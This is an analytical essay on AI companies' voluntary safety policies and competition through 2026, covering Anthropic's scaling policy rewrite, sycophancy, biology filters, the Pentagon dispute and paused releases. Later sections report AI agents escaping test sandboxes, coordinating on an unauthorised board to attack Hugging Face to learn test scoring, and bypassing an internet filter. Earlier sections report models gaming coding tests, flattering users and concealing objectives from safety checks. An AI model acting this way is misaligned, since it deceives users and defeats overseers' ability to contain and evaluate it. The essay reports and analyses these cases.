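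The copying condition helps explain why the frameworks spread so easily. A framework takes little work to write, and anyone can see whether a company has one, so c is small and v is close to 1. Publishing one also gives away hardly any business, so g is small too. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has tested its models properly, and a promise to pause requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that rivals will copy an easy, visible measure, but much weaker evidence about whether they'd follow a lab that actually stopped.

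### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

Anthropic revised the policy several times before it gave up the promise to pause. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic had found in its own review that the latest round was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

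On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. It switched on ASL-3 protections the same month. Critics could reasonably worry about a company adjusting a standard just before having to meet it, though Anthropic's reason for this change is plausible.

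Anthropic considers ASL-3 a success. To meet the standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous material. The cost was reasonable, and some other companies also added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic also counts as successes the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the laws that followed.

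The thresholds mostly failed to create the hoped-for agreement about risk. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed one, but its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had only a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

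A similar problem arose with the threshold for models that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But the company added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

Governments had also done less than the company hoped. According to Anthropic, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. The most demanding safeguards looked impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic's example is the highest security standard in a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. That standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably take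 help from national security agencies.

The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy. This counts in its favour, because quietly weakening the definitions would have kept the promise in name and been harder for outsiders to notice.

### Version 3.0: what replaced the promise to pause

The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old one, Anthropic had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It adds that if one lab paused and the others didn't, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not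 yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The lists hardly differ for AI that significantly helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For such AI, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the standard it recommends for everyone.

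The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is much wider for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that all developers be able to argue convincingly that nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe, not even users backed by the most powerful states or insiders up to the chief executive. Its own plans include research projects on security, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and better internal testing of its safeguards. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting the standard it recommends.

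An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that involve "highly capable" models and depend on its competitors. The company defines these models mainly by how much they speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
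| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The last row is almost a written promise to take part in a race to the top. It applies only when copying takes fairly few resources, which is also when the copying condition is easiest to satisfy. The appendix contains no commitment for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite.

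Anthropic no longer has to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that the company would not stop in that case. This slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic may still choose to stop. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

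Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't achieve it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

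If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the company's conclusions.

Risk Reports can make a company more candid than a pass-or-fail test does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on ways its assessment could be wrong, including that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This admission helps legislators and researchers, but it doesn't stop the company from continuing.

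### How competitor clauses let standards fall together

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it. Anthropic's policy already contained exceptions of this kind before 2026. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception introduced in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because lowering them would then add little to the danger.

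In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause in which it described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI followed in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not make severe harm meaningfully more likely. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

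Anthropic's clause is weaker than OpenAI's in where it places the burden of proof. OpenAI has to confirm that certain outside conditions hold before it loosens a safeguard, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful. Labs know little about each other's unreleased models, so Anthropic will often lack both kinds of evidence and have no duty to delay. Under both clauses, each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met.

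The copying condition can show how one careless lab could bring down the standards of others. Suppose three labs have promised to keep a safeguard, and add a term b for the cost of being seen to break a public promise. A lab keeps the safeguard when

v × r + f + b > c + g

This example uses the earlier numbers for a safeguard that outsiders can see half the time (v = 0.5, r = 4, f = 0, c = 1 and g = 2) and adds b = 1.5. One of the three labs then drops the safeguard. For simplicity, we assume this affects the other two only by changing what their promises require.

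| The lab's promise | Loss from dropping the safeguard | Gain from dropping it | Does the lab keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Competitor clause, before any rival drops it | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Competitor clause, after one rival drops it | 2 | 3 | No |

The clauses let the two remaining labs drop the safeguard without breaking their word, so b disappears and both labs drop a safeguard they would otherwise have kept. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival would slow the decline in the standard, but the rival would still determine how low it could go.

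Anthropic's argument corresponds to a larger g. If going without the safeguard would win a lab 5 units of business instead of 2, the lab would gain 6 and lose only 3.5 even with an unconditional promise, so it would break the promise or never make it. A conditional promise is then better than nothing, because it still binds the lab when rivals are careful. So the case for a clause depends on whether the lab would have abandoned an unconditional promise under pressure. A company that announces its clause years in advance also tells its rivals that its restraint depends on theirs. This could encourage them to be careful, but it could also assure them that they won't be alone if they skip a safeguard.

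### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer binding itself in advance. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have got a different impression. He thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

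He is right that the 2023 text contained an exception, but the example it gave was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, not a commercial rival with weaker safeguards. A reader in 2023 could have noticed the exception and still believed that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. He thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise, and agrees that an initial promise may have been a mistake. But he thinks a company that walks back a promise still faces consequences, even if it has a strong reason. He thinks the change made future trust and coordination harder, both between labs and between labs and governments. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic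 can't.

Mowshowitz is worried about b in the inequality above. A promise restrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company. When the lab with the best reputation for safety breaks a promise and keeps its customers and staff, every lab has less to fear from breaking its own. This is a stronger objection than a complaint about hypocrisy, because it would hold even if Anthropic were right that its old promise was unwise. It also counts against the race to the top, since rivals can follow a bad example too.

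Two days later, in a second post, Mowshowitz assessed the new version on its merits. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and its main requirement is a "strong argument". He thought the most valuable parts were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which senior figures can veto a major advance. But he argued that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what it thinks safety requires, so if Anthropic does less, its safety measures are inadequate by its own standard. He agreed with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic doesn't match those recommendations while it is in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

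Anthropic could correctly answer that no lab can make the industry safe by itself, but that doesn't explain why the company should fall short of its own standard when it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic seems to accept this point, because the first row of the appendix table requires it to delay in that situation. That commitment lapses once the company thinks its lead has gone. If all the rivals that catch up are careful, Anthropic must still delay until it is at least as safe as they are, but a single careless rival ends that duty.

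Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told TechCrunch that Anthropic had dropped its most important safety commitment, and compared this with promises that Google and OpenAI had abandoned. He blamed the companies, Anthropic less than the others, for resisting binding rules while asking the public to trust them to regulate themselves. His argument counts more against the hope that voluntary frameworks will hold when they become burdensome than against their influence on legislation, since several governments now require developers to publish a safety framework.

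### What changed after February 2026

Rivals had both loosened and tightened their frameworks before version 3.0. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. These changes and the rivals' competitor clauses all predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they can't be responses to it. If anything, Anthropic moved towards its rivals on competitor clauses. Later changes are harder to interpret because California's law has applied since January 2026, and a company that keeps its framework may only be complying with that law. A better sign of influence would be a rival that dropped a duty to pause and cited Anthropic's reasons, or one that kept the duty and used it to compete with Anthropic for recruits.

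Anthropic revised its own policy four more times by July, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose in general terms when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it also stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to the complete reports, and instead promised access to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Under the earlier arrangement, far more employees could have noticed if the public version was misleading.

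The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons also changed, in May. In February it covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the July text, the AI must be able to replace expertise that only a small number of leading specialists have, which is a stricter test of its ability. But the test for harm is looser, because the weapons now need only be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19.

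Some of the new public goals produced results. By April, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a more impressive goal in October, almost three months early. It built a system that finds ways round its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The company had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Non-binding goals can evidently get work done, at least when the work doesn't require the company to hold back a model.

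The more important test came when Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research. The February version set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April the company clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under the definition it had settled on by July, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if the company observed or expected a doubling in the pace of progress, as long as AI was plausibly a major cause and the doubling seemed likely to lead to further acceleration.

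Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold increase in scale in a year, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The July revision also narrowed the threshold by excluding cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic excluded these cases because it wanted to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, which a level pace would not show.

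On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast, because by the time slower evidence confirmed a doubling, the research behind it would already be finished. But the public can't check the forecast, because some of the figures used to make it are confidential.

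Under the policy, the decision called for the records, security research, behavioural checks and reports that Anthropic had itself listed. It did not by itself require a pause, which would depend on the appendix and therefore on what Anthropic knew about its competitors. At the end of the month Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety and was not responding to a specific incident. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing, whereas now the length of any delay is mostly up to the company.

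Anthropic may change the policy again. It told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy update to keep humans in control of that work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

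## What customers reward: sycophancy fixes, biology filters and the Pentagon contract

Jack Clark's bet that "a safer technology makes more money" depends on buyers noticing how safe a product is and acting on it. How much they can notice varies widely. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in its replies. Biologists who use Claude can see which of their requests Anthropic's filters block, but they can't see any attacks the filters prevent. In February 2026, anyone who followed the news could see that Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms.

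### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. One user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to be "proud" of them for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Another said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT appeared to reassure them.

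OpenAI acted within days. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so complaints could spread very quickly.

But customers had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks that this change, together with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it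 felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' reactions. The developer Simon Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

Users therefore rewarded individual flattering answers and objected only when the pattern became embarrassing. OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users like the model. This is an improvement in safety practice, and public complaints clearly helped bring it about. It is weaker evidence of a race to the top, because OpenAI was fixing its own product rather than copying a rival's.

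Anthropic's coding model that spring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had a reliability problem. It sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the underlying problem. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in May, about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. OpenAI fixed its problem much faster, but it could bring back an older model, while Anthropic needed a new one. Both companies had good commercial reasons to act, since a programmer soon notices when code doesn't work.

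It is harder to say how completely OpenAI fixed the flattery. Steven Adler, who once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own sycophancy tests on ChatGPT to see what OpenAI would have found if it had run such tests. He published the results on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), calling them "extremely weird" and concluding that "we're a long way from making AI behave". He had also warned in an interview with Fortune (2025) that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it when it is obvious.

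Subtle flattery is hard to catch, even for an attentive user. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that answers "No, you did not do anything wrong" flatters the user while contradicting them. Personal questions like this have no agreed right answer, so neither users nor developers can easily judge a single reply.

The problem remained a year later, although OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in long conversations. Fortune (2026) reported that a study published in *Science* in March 2026 found some sycophancy in all eleven leading systems it tested. They included Claude, even though Anthropic had done more public research on the subject than its rivals. Anthropic's own figures, relayed by Willison, put sycophancy at 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but at 25% of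 those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People may especially want agreement on these subjects, and no failed test will show them that the advice was bad.

### Has competition pushed companies towards alignment?

Will Rinehart thinks it has, and his data cover more than one bad update. They come from Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage, sycophancy and help with misuse. A second model scores the conversations. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even though their models became more capable.

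The scores are encouraging, but they don't show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, attributing it to researchers finally having a measurement they could try to improve. Rinehart also says that xAI is "a different story altogether", although it competes with the same companies. If competition were enough to produce alignment, xAI should have improved too.

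A company that trains its models with a particular audit in mind may also improve its score more than its models' behaviour. Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Rinehart accepts that the trend could fail as models become more capable.

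The software engineer Sean Goedecke is more pessimistic about commercial incentives. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, he calls sycophancy a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into doing what suits the company, and he expects the incentive to flatter users to persist. He and Rinehart can both be right, because competition improves the qualities customers reward, and customers often reward flattery as well as working code.

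Rinehart's broader argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies discover what is safe largely by trial and error. He favoured building the capacity to recover from mistakes over trying to predict them all. The ChatGPT episode fits this view well, because OpenAI recognised the mistake within days and could undo it. But trial and error works only if mistakes show up early and can be reversed, and an engineered epidemic might not meet either condition.

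### Why a strict biology filter loses customers

A classifier against biological weapons typically gives each request a score, and the company blocks requests that score above a cut-off it chooses. A scientist developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may ask nearly the same question, so their scores overlap. If Anthropic lowers the cut-off to catch more dangerous requests, it also blocks more legitimate ones.

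Some invented numbers show how lopsided the exchange can be. Suppose customers send a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Setting | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones | 10 | about 5,000 |
| Stricter: catches 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 3% of harmless ones | 1 | about 30,000 |

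The stricter setting stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones. This may be well worth it if one of the nine could lead to a pandemic. But the 25,000 requests come from paying customers, while the people spared a pandemic will never know that Anthropic protected them. A more accurate classifier would block fewer harmless requests for the same protection, though it would still block some as long as harmless and dangerous requests look alike.

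Amodei described this problem in his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full. He wrote that catching nearly all dangerous requests still produces "significant false positives", even after months of work on the classifiers. He called the biologists' complaints and the rivals' advertising of looser filters very painful, because biomedical science is a field where Anthropic particularly wants customers. He also said the company had found and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

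His account is plausible, but he gave no figures for refusals or lost sales, and he was defending Anthropic's record at the time. Customers could also prefer another company's model because it is better at biology, not because its filter is looser. An outside tester could settle part of this by putting the same harmless and dangerous requests to every company's models and publishing how often each one refuses the harmless requests and answers the dangerous ones. Testing the harmless requests would be easy, but testing the dangerous ones would need experts and some secrecy, since a public list of requests that get past the filters would help attackers.

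Other companies have added biology classifiers too, so Anthropic's basic idea spread. If Amodei is right about their sales pitch, though, their filters are less strict than Anthropic's. A company can easily advertise that it has a filter, and a lenient one annoys few customers. Each further step towards catching everything blocks more of customers' work, for a benefit they can't see.

Checking who customers are and giving recognised scientists more freedom could reduce the cost. The checks would have to be reliable, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its verification of customers varies with how they get access to its models. Insurers could also help by charging careless companies more, but premiums would not reflect the worst cases. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also warned that a catastrophe caused by AI might exceed what the whole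 insurance industry can cover.

### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

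After the negotiations broke down, the government did more than stop buying from Anthropic. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated it a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and military suppliers had to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In March the government applied the designation under two separate laws, which led to two court cases.

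OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the government's response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Google followed, according to *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* by the Financial Times journalist Madhumita Murgia. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and had negotiated its own safeguards. Anthropic's public stand may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without any safeguards, which would be a modest success for the race to the top. But critics said OpenAI's agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. If they are right, OpenAI won the business while adopting little of Anthropic's restraint.

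Consumers reacted differently from the Pentagon, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the refusal. This is the clearest sign in any of these episodes that buyers rewarded an AI company for a sacrifice it made on principle. But the evidence is limited, because a chart position doesn't show how many people went on to pay or how long they stayed, and Anthropic was also getting a great deal of free publicity.

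### What the refusal cost, in court and in sales

Anthropic won its case in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. She noted that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, and that officials were still discussing work with its newer Mythos model. Her ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything, and she wrote that it remained "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

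The company lost the other case a month later, on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic had already resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building restrictions into its product.

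Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Meanwhile, contractors that use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts or having to replace Claude at short notice.

The gains and losses are difficult to compare, because the largest figures are also the hardest to attribute to the refusal.

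| | Figure | Did the refusal cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost: the Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | Yes |
| Lost: wider business | Billions of dollars, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic says the Pentagon's exclusion did, but no court has set damages |
| Gained: app downloads | First place in Apple's chart | Probably, given the timing |
| Gained: private investment in May | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion | Unlikely to be more than a small part |
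| Gained: share sale in November | $81.3 billion | Unlikely to be more than a small part |

Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so most of the danger came from others who might avoid the company. Anthropic warned investors that customers could delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its estimate of billions in lost business, reported in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, is hard to check, and a company suing over its treatment has reason to estimate high. Amodei wrote that the stand "could have seriously damaged the company's future", which fairly describes the risk even though the worst did not happen.

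The refusal evidently did not frighten off investors. The May funding round made Anthropic more valuable than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The November share sale raised more than any previous stock market listing, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. This shows that an AI company can refuse a powerful customer and survive, but not that the refusal paid for itself, because investors had many other reasons to want a stake in a fast-growing company. The example would be much less informative for executives at a lab that earned a third of its revenue from defence.

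### Whose safety the buyer pays for

Customers reward safety they notice in daily use, such as code that works, more reliably than safeguards that protect strangers. But they often overlook mild flattery or enjoy it.

Claude's rise in the App Store suggests that safeguards protecting people other than the customer might indirectly earn a company money. Customers who can't inspect a filter may still trust a company more after seeing it give up a contract, and the revenue from that trust could help pay for safeguards they never see. But a company could also earn the same trust with one public sacrifice and then spend less on all the safeguards customers can't see.

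Some buyers will pay to avoid a safeguard. The Pentagon understood Anthropic's restrictions well and wanted a supplier without them, and some biologists apparently want a more permissive model. For such buyers, r in the copying condition is negative, because a lab gains business when they see that it lacks the safeguard. With r = −1 and the earlier costs (c = 1 and g = 2), a lab whose buyers can tell half the time whether it has the safeguard would copy it only if the legal penalty exceeded 3.5. If buyers could always tell, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Making safety easier to see therefore helps only when the people who see it want more of it. The Pentagon dispute gave labs even less reason to copy, because the government penalized the company that had the safeguard.

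## Holding models back in 2026, and whether rivals followed

Holding back a model is costly, and rivals have little commercial reason to do the same. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos models from most customers for months, and later put off training its next frontier model. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a planned release, while Google and Meta reported a restricted launch and a delay. But OpenAI acted mainly because its own AI agents had broken out of their tests, and there is little evidence that Anthropic's example influenced Google or Meta.

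### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. They were good enough at hacking that the company wanted stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before it sold them to everyone. In April it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. It released them generally in June, once the safeguards were ready.

The partners got the model first because attackers and defenders can use the same skill. A model that finds a hole in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have to repair flaws in their software while attackers are already looking for them. A two-month head start lets defenders repair many of those flaws first.

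In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. In return, many companies secured their systems before models with such skills were widely available. He gave no figure for lost sales.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Safety concerns probably caused only part of that delay, because any lab needs time to test a new model and prepare to sell it. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched in April, it gave up two months of general sales. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the sacrifices Amodei listed, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

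Defenders benefited whether or not any rival copied Anthropic, but their head start would have ended early if a rival had released an equally skilled model before June. A lab that reached the same level in July had less reason to stage its own release, because such models were already on sale. Staging a release would matter again when a lab reached a new level of hacking skill, as OpenAI believed it had in September.

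### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

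Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A month later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company had slowed both the development and the release of new models.

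The second pause came in September. During a training task, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned a public chatbot. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September and reported that OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents that included this one. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own systems.

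At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. According to *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the newsletter Moveable Feed, researchers inside the company had raised the concerns. If so, OpenAI's staff influenced this decision more than any rival did.

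### Was OpenAI following Anthropic?

OpenAI's own explanation suggests that its September pause wasn't a deliberate attempt to match its rivals' standards, because the company didn't know what those standards were. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

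The dates also count against the idea that Anthropic led the way. On 9 September, three days before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's wish for a slowdown. When Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, he said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Hugging Face attack, one company's accident, had helped persuade both men that AI was moving too fast, and Amodei gave it as one of his reasons for writing.

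Anthropic had accidents too. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had announced its first pause thirteen days earlier, so if either company set an example that month, it was OpenAI.

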